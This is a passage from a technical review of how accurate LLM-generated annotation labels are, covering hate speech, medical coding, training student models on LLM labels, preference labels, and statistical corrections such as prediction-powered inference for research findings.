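An LLM can therefore be the better choice for a project that can afford only one or two annotators per item, even if it is a poor guide to what the group thinks. Adding more human answers keeps reducing sampling error, whereas repeated answers from one LLM mostly repeat its bias. Amin and colleagues found that averaging several samples from the same model or mixing models from different companies helped only modestly.

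Switching on a model's reasoning mode made some estimates worse. Judging by the reasoning traces, this was probably because the models shifted from estimating how many people would object to a comment to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity. Calderon and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning often hurt agreement with human annotators.

### Hate speech in Bangla

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 LLMs on labeling 5,000 Bangla social media comments as "not hateful" or as one of five kinds of harmful speech. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three graduate students. The prompts also told each LLM to answer as an annotator with a certain identity, such as female or not female, to see whether its labels changed.

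No model met the criteria for a "human-like" annotator, but the criteria were very strict. Among other things, they required an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85 on a task where people often disagree, so a model could fail them without being worse than a typical person. The scores are more informative. For example, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.42 when it labelled comments in the role of a politician, which is too low for most uses.

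Hasan and colleagues conclude that smaller models often did better than larger ones. Their clearest advantage was consistency. Qwen 2.5 7B changed fewer than 1% of its labels when its assigned identity switched from female to not female, while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% when its identity switched from journalist to not journalist. The comparison is rough because the identities differ. Qwen's labels also matched the reference labels poorly, with an F1 of only 0.41 as a female annotator.

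The LLMs also had to justify their labels, and most of their justifications closely resembled the human-written ones, even when the labels were wrong. Although Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity scores they used tend to be high for almost any fluent text, a convincing explanation is still poor evidence that a label is right.

Most of these models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better in Bangla, although even recent models failed some of Omar and colleagues' tests.

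### Choosing among hundreds or thousands of labels

Models confused labels in Bangla even with only six to choose from. F1 improved when Hasan and colleagues reduced the list step by step to two labels, testing the smallest model in each family. Removing "offensive", which overlaps with most of the other categories, helped most. A shorter list makes the task easier for any annotator, but the gain from removing "offensive" suggests that overlap between labels matters as well as their number.

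Without a list of labels to choose from, an LLM can produce far too many. In *LabelMate*, Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM, label 13,210 bug reports and feature requests from 30 software projects in its own words. It produced 8,020 different labels and used 62% of them for only one report each. A label used only once is useless for finding related reports, even if it describes its own report fairly.

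Johnston and colleagues merged labels with similar meanings into a list of 275. For each new report, they found similar reports that already had labels and gave the LLM only a relevant part of the list. This method was 90% accurate, which was better than showing the LLM all 275 labels. But another LLM, DeepSeek-R1 70B, judged the accuracy, so the figure measures how often one model accepted another's label, which may differ from how often a project's maintainers would have accepted it.

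Medical coding is a harder test because it has official answers and strong competitors. For billing and statistics, hospitals assign each patient's record a set of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The American version has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes, and one record may need a dozen.

*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two LLMs with PLM-ICD, a supervised classifier. PLM-ICD is a smaller language model trained on coded hospital records, and it gives every code on its list a score. The comparison uses two collections of records, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, first with each collection's 50 most common codes and then with its full set. The table shows F1 scores for PLM-ICD and for Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two LLMs.

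| Method | MIMIC-III, 50 codes | MIMIC-III, full set | MIMIC-IV, 50 codes | MIMIC-IV, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| LLM, best prompt | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| LLM, trained on coded records | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| LLM, with reinforcement learning as well | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Prompting alone worked very poorly for such a small model, partly because the model often invented codes or ignored the required format. Training fixed most of these problems. The trained LLM matched or beat PLM-ICD on 50 codes, but both did worse on the full set of codes, where the LLM fell behind PLM-ICD.

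These F1 scores count every code assignment equally, so common codes dominate them. When each code has equal weight instead, the LLM trails by more on the full set, scoring 0.19 against 0.28 on MIMIC-III and 0.21 against 0.24 on MIMIC-IV. Wang and colleagues suggest that rare codes are the main difficulty. A classifier scores every code, but an LLM can assign only the codes it recalls. The "full" sets left out codes with fewer than ten training examples, so the test did not cover the rarest codes.

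A larger LLM does better from a prompt, but it still misses most of the codes. In *KREL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose from all of the roughly 70,000 codes, and it found only a quarter of the correct ones on two sets of records. They then split the task into stages. GPT-4o first rewrote the diagnoses in a record as search queries. A search of the code list returned an average of 467 candidates per record, which included 73% of the correct codes. A second model reduced these to 49, which included 62%. GPT-4o then checked those 49 against the record and kept about ten. The staged process raised F1 from 0.30 to 0.51 on one set and from 0.31 to 0.39 on the other.

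The first search missed over a quarter of the correct codes, and the later stages could recover almost none of them. Only about 1% of the search's candidates were right, so it would have been useless without the later stages. GPT-4o was much better at rejecting wrong codes from a short list than at recalling the right ones from memory.

Supervised classifiers do not always score higher than LLMs. With a restricted list of codes, Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.49 on the MDACE dataset, against 0.48 for PLM-ICD, and 0.70 on ACI-Bench, against 0.42. (The PLM-ICD scores come from an earlier paper.) *From Documents to Spans* (2026) found a similar pattern with a medically trained 8-billion-parameter LLM. The paper suggests that the classifiers had overfitted to MIMIC-IV, which supplied most of their training data. PLM-ICD's advantage in Wang and colleagues' study may therefore depend on test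 records that resemble its training records.

Classifiers also need examples of each label. *MATCH* (2026), a study of tagging scientific articles, notes that specialised methods can handle millions of labels but typically learn from labelled data, which doesn't exist for most of the concepts in the study. An LLM can still read a label's definition when there are no examples.

Where labelled data exists, supervised models and LLMs can work together. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), a supervised model suggested broad diagnosis codes, and an LLM re-ranked them in the 32% of cases that a filter selected. The system's error rate was 17%, compared with 26% for the supervised model alone. The LLM accounts for only part of the improvement, because the system also added a non-LLM ranker and a step that combined the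 results.

All these coding results come from GPT-4o or open models with at most a few billion parameters, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do on a full code set. Those models would still have to find a rare code among 70,000, but they may have learned many more of the codes.

### What makes a task suitable

LLMs do best when the instructions define the answer precisely and the item contains it. In the terrorism study, experts accepted the LLM's suggested country 92% of the time but its suggested location only 40%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the definitions, since "location" could mean anything from a region to a particular building. Missing information caused more serious errors. When the articles gave no casualty count, the correct entry was "not available", but most models recognised only about a quarter of these cases and made up a value for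 the rest.

Agreement between LLMs is another useful sign of how well they will agree with people. Across the ten software tasks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.65. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Agreement between people is a weaker predictor. The same calculation on Ahmed and colleagues' averages gives about 0.45, mainly because of the warnings. But LLMs can also make the same mistakes. On the vaccination excerpts, GPT-4 and Llama had an F1 of 0.62 against each other, but neither scored above 0.47 against unaided people. Low agreement between LLMs is therefore a good reason to keep a task with people, but high agreement only justifies running a proper test.

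LLMs estimate the opinions of some groups better than others. Using a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, Amin and colleagues found that an LLM's error grew as they made the group more specific, for instance by moving from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. The error was also generally larger for less common groups. People also beat most LLMs at estimating how men's and non-binary people's reactions to the same comment would differ. An LLM that is accurate about the average reaction may therefore be a poor tool for studying differences between groups.

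Models that have learned from examples are better at specialised distinctions, especially outside English. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models could recognise Turkish light-verb constructions, in which the verb adds little meaning, like "take" in "take a walk". LLMs with no examples in the prompt were good at rejecting other phrases but missed most of the real constructions. Small classifiers trained on Turkish data found 67% to 80% of them.

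Accuracy also depends on how detailed the labels are, even within one task. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained and tested on synthetic patient notes had an F1 of 0.86 for the broad category of a diagnosis and 0.70 for the exact code. A researcher who needs only the category can ask for that and avoid many of the errors.

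## Training another model on LLM labels

PLM-ICD learned medical coding from records that people had already coded. Many tasks have no existing human labels, but an LLM can supply the training labels instead, as in *LittleLearner*, which sorted web pages by school grade. Researchers often call the LLM the teacher and the smaller model trained on its labels the student. Before training the student, they may discard doubtful labels or combine the answers of several LLMs.

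The last step is to test the student against human labels or, for measurable facts, against measurements. A test against more of the teacher's labels would only show how well the student copies the teacher.

### Random and patterned errors

Suppose an LLM labels comments as hostile or not, and flips the correct answer at random at a rate e. Take all the comments with a certain wording, and let p be the share of them that really are hostile. The share that the LLM labels hostile is

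q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below 0.5, q is above 0.5 exactly when p is. The best classifier picks the more common label for each wording, so it makes the same choices with flipped labels as with correct ones. With enough labels, the student can become more accurate than its teacher.

The flips do slow learning. They shrink the difference that the student has to detect to 1 − 2e times its original size, and sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the student needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without them.

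| Random error rate (e) | Labels needed, relative to correct ones | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 640 correct labels |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times | 360 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times | 160 |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 40 |

This only works if both categories have the same error rate. Suppose the LLM misses 30% of the hostile comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A comment with probability p of being hostile is then labeled hostile with probability q = 0.05 + 0.65p, which is above one half only when p is above 0.69. The student will flag too few comments, however many labels it gets.

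Errors that depend on an item's content are worse than random ones. Suppose an LLM mislabels every comment about border control, which make up 10% of the total, and labels the rest correctly. The student can learn this mistake as easily as it learns the correct labels, and more labels will reinforce it, so the student's accuracy will level off at about 90%. A teacher that is wrong at random 20% of the time could produce a better student, so a teacher's overall error rate is a poor guide to how useful its labels are.

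LLM errors tend to follow patterns because the same model, with the same biases, labels every item. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an AI judge's score as the reply's true quality plus a bias that depends on the reply, such as one toward long answers.

### Why 11,451 LLM labels lost to 1,497 human ones

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough check on whether a teacher's errors are random. The researchers trained four small language models to recognise tweets about specific cyber threats. Two experts had labelled 1,497 training tweets and 400 test tweets, and the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled another 11,451. All the LLM work, including choosing the teacher, cost less than 70 cents. The table shows the students' F1 scores on the test tweets,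 averaged over five runs.

| Student | 1,497 human labels | 1,497 LLM labels | 11,451 LLM labels | All human and LLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 0.954 | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| CySecBERT | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| SecRoBERTa | 0.935 | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.939 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 0.947 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.945 |

On a sample of the expert-labelled tweets, the teacher was right 90% of the time. All four students did worse when trained on its 11,451 labels than on 1,497 human labels. If the teacher's errors had been random, its labels would have been equivalent to about 7,400 correct ones, and the students should have done at least as well as with the human labels. With the teacher's labels, their scores were close to its own F1 of 0.92, as we would expect if they had learned its mistakes.

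The value of LLM labels depends on whether the researcher already has human labels. Student models trained only on LLM labels reached about 98% of the F1 of those trained on human labels. For a team with no labels, that is very good value for 70 cents. But adding the LLM labels to the human ones lowered the scores of three students by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points and raised the fourth's by 0.4. With only five runs, none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The human labels were also unusually clean, because Kurniawan and colleagues had dropped the 103 tweets on which the experts disagreed.

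### Expanding an expert-labelled dataset

Security analysts link each publicly recorded software vulnerability (a CVE) to the techniques that an attacker could use with it. The techniques come from ATT&CK, a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains, and a vulnerability can have several. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) used 1,207 vulnerabilities labelled by MITRE's experts to build a classifier for this job, keeping 121 of them for testing. Many of the 57 techniques that the classifier could assign had very few examples, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to add more with an LLM.

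They first compared the labels of the LLM, Qwen 3.5 122B, with the experts' labels on the test vulnerabilities, and its F1 was only 0.39. They then added new vulnerabilities labeled by the LLM to the training data and left the test data unchanged. Recall@5 is the share of the experts' techniques that appear in the classifier's first five suggestions. Macro-F1 weights rare and common techniques equally.

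| Training data | Recall@5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0.673 | 0.177 |
| With 297 LLM-labelled vulnerabilities | 0.655 | 0.169 |
| With 984 LLM-labelled vulnerabilities | 0.651 | 0.151 |

The drop in recall is within the noise, but the drop in macro-F1 with 984 additions is probably real. The extra labels hurt the rare techniques they were supposed to help.

When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy trained the classifier on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the expert data, every measure kept rising. The last 250 or so expert-labelled vulnerabilities raised recall@5 by 0.017, while adding 297 LLM-labelled ones lowered it by 0.018. A lack of room for improvement therefore can't explain the drop.

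They infer that the LLM's mistakes were concentrated on the rare techniques, while common techniques gained examples. The LLM's omissions probably contributed, because it found only 36% of the techniques the experts had assigned, and this kind of training treats every technique missing from a label as a "no". The LLM also agreed with the experts slightly less than the classifier already did (0.39 against 0.41), so, as with the tweets, the teacher was no better than a student trained on human labels. That comparison is easy to make before labelling thousands of items, although a weaker teacher can still help if its errors are random.

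Two early results from this experiment were misleading. In a single run, the LLM labels appeared to lower recall@5 by 0.050. Across five runs with different random seeds, they appeared to raise it by 0.030, but a repeat with a new baseline showed no gain. In each run, the training program had saved whichever of 40 versions of the classifier scored best on the test data, so each reported score was partly luck. Three runs with identical settings had scored 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685. The scores in the table come from a corrected procedure that chooses the version on separate data. Many reported gains from LLM labels are no larger than the spread across those three runs, so a result from one run on a small test set deserves little trust.

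### When the human labels are noisy

LLM labels have done better when compared with crowd workers' labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowd workers labelled 3,800 training comments, one worker per comment, for $316. GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments for $4, and a larger pool of 24,774 for $28, not counting $6 to find comments about immigration. The test labels came from majority votes of three or six people. The table gives macro-F1 scores, averaged over ten runs.

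| Student | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.724 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

With the larger pool, GPT-5.2's labels beat the human ones by 0.024 to 0.045 for three of the four student models, at about a tenth of the cost. The human labels were much less reliable here than in the two security studies. The crowd workers' average kappa with each other was 0.47, against 0.89 for the experts who labelled the tweets. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) also used noisy crowd labels and found that training with additional LLM-labelled data beat human labels alone in 12 of 18 test cases. An LLM seems to be a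 good replacement for one hurried annotator per item but a poor one for careful experts, though these results come from different tasks.

GPT-5.2's errors still had patterns. On comments about border control, every combination of model and prompt that Hakimi and colleagues tried had a flagging rate 45 to 63 percentage points higher than people's. A better prompt removed some of the other patterns. When they asked GPT-5.2 a single question about hostility, its flagging rate for comments about welfare and economic competition was 29 points too high. When they first asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively, the excess fell to about one point. With 3,800 labels, the two-question prompt raised the student models' scores by 0.018 to 0.050.

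Models trained on LLM labels were also more confident when they were wrong. The share of errors made with over 90% confidence was 2–14% for models trained on human labels, 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5 labels. One likely reason is that people label similar comments inconsistently, which makes a model trained on their labels less confident, while an LLM repeats the same mistakes. A website that sends only low-confidence decisions to moderators would therefore catch fewer of the errors made by a model trained on LLM labels.

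### Choosing, filtering and combining labels

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed to train a model. The student trains on a small labelled set, selects the items whose labels would improve it most (often those it predicts least confidently), and trains again once they are labelled. Hakimi and colleagues started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. Replacing human annotators with GPT-5.2 changed the final scores by −0.027 to +0.014, depending on the student. Using Qwen3.5 instead of people lowered them by 0.012 to 0.052.

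None of the four selection methods reliably beat picking comments at random, whoever supplied the labels. This may be because an LLM had already filtered the pool for relevance, so a random comment was nearly as informative as a carefully chosen one. Cost is a stronger argument against active learning with an LLM. Each LLM label cost a tenth of a cent, so labeling fewer comments saves little. Having GPT-5.2 label everything cost less than the $44 spent on the 530 human labels.

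*Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) combined several small LLMs into one annotator and used their disagreements to spot unreliable labels. This worked better than any single LLM and about as well as human annotation, so its advantage over human labels was lower cost.

Filtering has similar limits. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) tested two common remedies on four datasets: discarding low-confidence labels and combining several LLM annotations of each item. They closed only 60–75% of the gap to human labels. Both remedies are good at removing errors that vary from one answer to the next, but they miss errors that the LLM makes confidently every time.

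Requiring different LLMs to agree is a stricter filter. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained a model to match text to accounting rules, using either 1,616 matches labelled by people or 4,930 on which three LLMs had agreed. The human labels gave slightly better results on rules in the training data, but the LLM labels gave better results on new rules (40% against 36% with one version of the model and 48% against 32% with another). All the confidence intervals overlapped, and the test included only 25 new rules, so the experiment was too small to show that the two sources are equally good.

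### Preference labels

Chatbot developers also need labels that record which of two replies is better. They use these preferences to train a reward model, which scores new replies while the chatbot is learning. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and compared ways of adding more preference pairs. The score rose by 0.1 points when LLMs alone decided which pairs to keep, and by 2.3 points when people decided. LLM annotation raised the score by 0.9 points more when the LLMs were shown similar pairs that people had already labelled.

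The annotators could use search engines and LLMs, so the 2.3-point gain doesn't measure only human judgement. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points, while people with the full tools and guidelines improved it by 3.2. The starting data also included LLM-checked pairs, so these gains are not measured against human labels alone.

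Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, directly compared training image generators on human labels alone with training them on both human and LLM labels. They trained two generators on 1,250 pairs of images with human preferences, without a separate reward model, then added 3,750 pairs labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text. The scores are from PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image.

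| Image generator and dataset | 1,250 human pairs | AI pairs added | AI pairs added, with correction | 5,000 human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.27 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | +0.08 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.05 |

The correction uses the human-labelled pairs to estimate how the AI labels distort training, then subtracts that distortion. Without the correction, adding more AI labels eventually lowered the score. In the first setting, the score peaked at 21.82 with about 8,000 AI pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, below the 21.76 from human pairs alone. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

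Some of the corrected method's gain did not come from the AI labels. Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, an older model whose preferences matched people's only about half the time, no better than chance. In the first setting, the corrected method scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels and 21.91 with Qwen's, so the method itself must have helped in some other way. The second setting is better evidence that good AI labels matter, because CLIP's labels gave no gain over the human pairs, while Qwen's gave a gain of 0.26.

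Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, argue that mixing a few human preferences into many AI ones does not generally remove systematic bias. Their experiments tested random errors rather than systematic bias. They simulated AI labels by flipping 40% of the correct ones at random, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, a language model trained on the uncorrected mix beat its untrained version 84% of the time. It won 93% of the time with a correction and 96% with entirely correct labels.

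They did not train a model on the correct fifth of the labels alone, which might have beaten the mix. About a third of the labels in the mix were wrong, so by the earlier calculation the mix was worth about 13% as many correct labels, less than the correct fifth alone. If 40% of the AI labels are wrong at random, a plain mix needs more than fifteen AI labels for every human one to beat the human labels alone. If the random error rate is below 25%, adding AI labels should always help.

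People can also relabel only the pairs that an LLM has probably mislabelled. *RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model to find those pairs, and it matched the accuracy of a fully human-labelled dataset with 6–7% of the human annotation effort.

### Inaccurate labels as a starting point

Very inaccurate labels can still be useful if later training can correct the student model's errors. Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Thrills*, showed this without an LLM. They trained neural networks to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. To make the labels, they ran a conventional solver on 800 problems and stopped it after half a second on each, long before it had good answers. They first trained the networks to imitate these answers. They then trained them without labels, scoring each network's solutions by the problem's objective and by how badly they broke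 the constraints.

The table shows the average objective for two training methods, where lower is better. FSNet adds a step that pushes each solution towards meeting the constraints.

| Method | No labels | Random labels first | Inaccurate solver labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −0.06 | 3.89 | −3.29 |
| FSNet | −0.73 | 1.46 | −3.28 |

A network trained only on the inaccurate labels scored 22.49, so those labels were useless as final answers. But because they came from unfinished solutions, they still reflected how the right answer changes from one problem to the next, which gave the network a good starting point for the second stage. The random labels covered the same range of values but lacked that structure, and they were worse than no labels. More accurate labels made no clear difference to the final result, even when the solver had up to ten seconds per problem.

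Nguyen and colleagues also stopped the first stage early, when the network's solutions scored best on the real problem. Further training made it better at imitating the labels but worse at the task. The labels did not always save time. The simpler method took 480 seconds to reach the same quality with them, including the time to make them, and 180 seconds without them.

The second stage depended on a score that can be calculated without labels, as in an optimisation problem. Hate-speech classification has no such score, so people have to supply the later corrections. One way is to train a model first on the LLM's labels and then on a smaller set of human labels. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares this approach with mixing the two sets from the start.

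## Correcting research results that rest on LLM labels

When a finding is based directly on LLM labels, no later training stage can correct the labeling errors, and even very accurate labels can create a false difference between groups.

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 posts by men with 1,000 by women, and exactly 20% of each group's posts are hostile. The LLM never flags a harmless post, but it catches 90% of the hostile posts by men and only 70% of those by women. It labels 96% of all the posts correctly. Yet it marks 18% of the men's posts as hostile and 14% of the women's, a difference that is significant on a standard test (p = 0.015). More data makes the false difference look more certain. With 10,000 posts per group, it is still four points, but the p-value is practically zero.

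The share of hostile posts that the LLM reports for a group is

reported share = f + (s − f)p

where p is the true share, s is the share of hostile posts that the LLM catches, and f is the share of harmless posts that it flags. If s and f are the same for both groups, the reported difference is s − f times the real one, so the errors shrink a real difference but can't create one. If s or f differs between the groups, the errors can create a difference, hide one or reverse it.

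In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which an annotator had to spot a drug's side effect. The drug's true effect, as a logistic regression coefficient, was 1.0. Labels from an annotator that flipped 15% of them at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were about 94% accurate. One missed more side effects among patients who took the drug, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed more among those who didn't, which gave 1.43.

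Yang and Wang also reran two published studies with labels from eight LLMs. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils, where human graders' essay scores had given an effect of 0.44. All eight LLMs found a positive effect, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The LLM whose scores best matched the graders' did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. The other study had found that Russian state television linked Russian officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Two of the eight LLMs gave the opposite result. The original labels came from crowd workers, so they aren't a fully reliable standard either, but the direction of the finding shouldn't depend on the choice of LLM.

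LLM errors can correlate with characteristics that a researcher would not think to check. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found that LLM errors in coding a set of interviews varied with whether the speaker was a refugee and with the gender of the speaker's eldest child. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues shifted LLMs' annotations, which could easily distort a comparison of famous and obscure companies.

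### How often the conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 LLMs label texts for 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with every set of LLM labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted an LLM-based conclusion as wrong if the LLM labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, showed none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

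GPT-4o was the most reliable model. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With these two cases weighted equally, GPT-4o's labels led to wrong conclusions 31% of the time. The smallest models had an error rate of 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

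These rates partly reflect a strict definition of error. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM labels give 0.06, that counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but remained common far from it. The models tested are also old by now. But Baumann and colleagues had removed texts that annotators disagreed on, which should have made the tasks easier.

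Accurate labels offered only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half of the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict how often the conclusions were wrong.

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any case where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose. A researcher who picked the right combination of model and prompt could easily have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, hidden 98% of the real differences, and reversed 68% of them. With at least 90 combinations to choose from, some false results would turn up by chance alone, but a researcher limited to the seven best models could still have produced a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses. Readers would see only the combination that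 worked, so Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu did a similar study in 2025, relabelling the data from 14 political science papers with 15 LLMs. Yang (2025) wrote in an online summary that the new labels often altered the original conclusions. An unsigned web page, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, reports that 37% of conclusions changed in sign or significance, but Yang's summary gives no figure to confirm this.

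### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels on a small random sample of the items to estimate the LLM's bias and remove it. The corrected estimate is the average LLM label over all the items, plus the average of the human label minus the LLM label on the sample.

Suppose an LLM marks 30% of 10,000 texts as positive. On 500 randomly chosen texts, it marks 32% as positive and people mark 26%. The LLM's figure is about six points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%. This is lower than the 26% estimate from the human labels alone because the LLM found more positives in the sample than in the whole collection, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many positive texts.

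With N items in total and n of them checked, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(LLM) / N + Var(human − LLM) / n

(This assumes the checked texts are separate from the rest. The result differs slightly if they are part of the same collection.) The first term is small because LLM labels are cheap enough to make N large, so precision depends mostly on the second. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(human) / n, so the LLM helps only if its differences from the human labels vary less than the human labels do. A constant bias does no harm because the correction removes it.

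For yes-or-no labels, Var(human − LLM) is the share of items on which the two disagree, minus the square of the average difference. In the example, the average difference is fixed at six percentage points, but the disagreement rate could be 6% or higher. The table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without the LLM.

| Texts on which the LLM and people disagree | 500 human labels with PPI are worth | With the best weight |
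|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,100 |
| 15% | 610 | 830 |
| 20% | 460 | 680 |

At 20% disagreement, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the LLM. The last column avoids this with a weight λ (lambda) that controls how much the LLM's labels count:

estimate = 26% + λ × (30% − 32%)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction (24%), and setting it to 0 gives the human-only estimate (26%). The best λ for the 10% row is about 0.7, which gives 24.6%.

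If the LLM labels an unlimited number of items and λ is at its best value, each human label is worth as much as 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the human and LLM labels. At a correlation of 0.5, each label is worth only 1.3, so a moderately good LLM saves little human work. Each label is worth about 2 at a correlation of 0.7 and 5.3 at 0.9.

An older approach estimates how often the LLM is right on positive items and on negative ones, then uses those two rates to estimate the true share of positive items. This approach is unreliable when few items have human labels. In a simulation from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a sample of 20 human labels contained only about three positive items, and the estimated accuracy on positives was typically off by 0.3. PPI doesn't need these separate rates.

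### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Developers also use LLMs as judges to estimate how often another model answers correctly, and they can correct the judge's verdicts in the same way. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, these corrections can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

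The formula for ρ shows why in a simple case, where every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is right about 80 of the 100 answers. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 20 wrong answers, in which case its 20 errors are all rejections of correct ones. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.61, so each human label is worth 1.6 labels used without the judge. If the model and the judge are both right 95% of the time, each label is worth at most 1.9, and the value never exceeds 2 when the two are equally accurate.

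The limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when a strong judge evaluates a weaker model, or to ordinary text labelling, where there is no evaluated model to compare with the LLM. In text labelling, 500 labels can be worth 1,400, as in the first row of the table. In experiments, however, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the limit allows.

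### Correcting a regression

The LLM's bias differs between men's and women's posts, so a single correction for the whole collection would not fix the comparison. The researcher could instead have people check 250 random posts from each group, then use those checks to correct each group's share separately. This would remove the false difference on average, but the standard error of the corrected difference would be just over two percentage points, so the study would miss a real difference of four points more often than not.

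Design-based supervised learning (DSL), a method from Egami and colleagues, extends this kind of correction to regressions with many variables. In its simplest form, a text that nobody checked keeps its LLM label, while a checked text gets

LLM label + (human label − LLM label) / π

π is the probability that the researcher picks that text for checking. If π is 0.05, the researcher multiplies each correction by 20, because each checked text represents about 20 like it. The researcher then runs the regression on the adjusted values.

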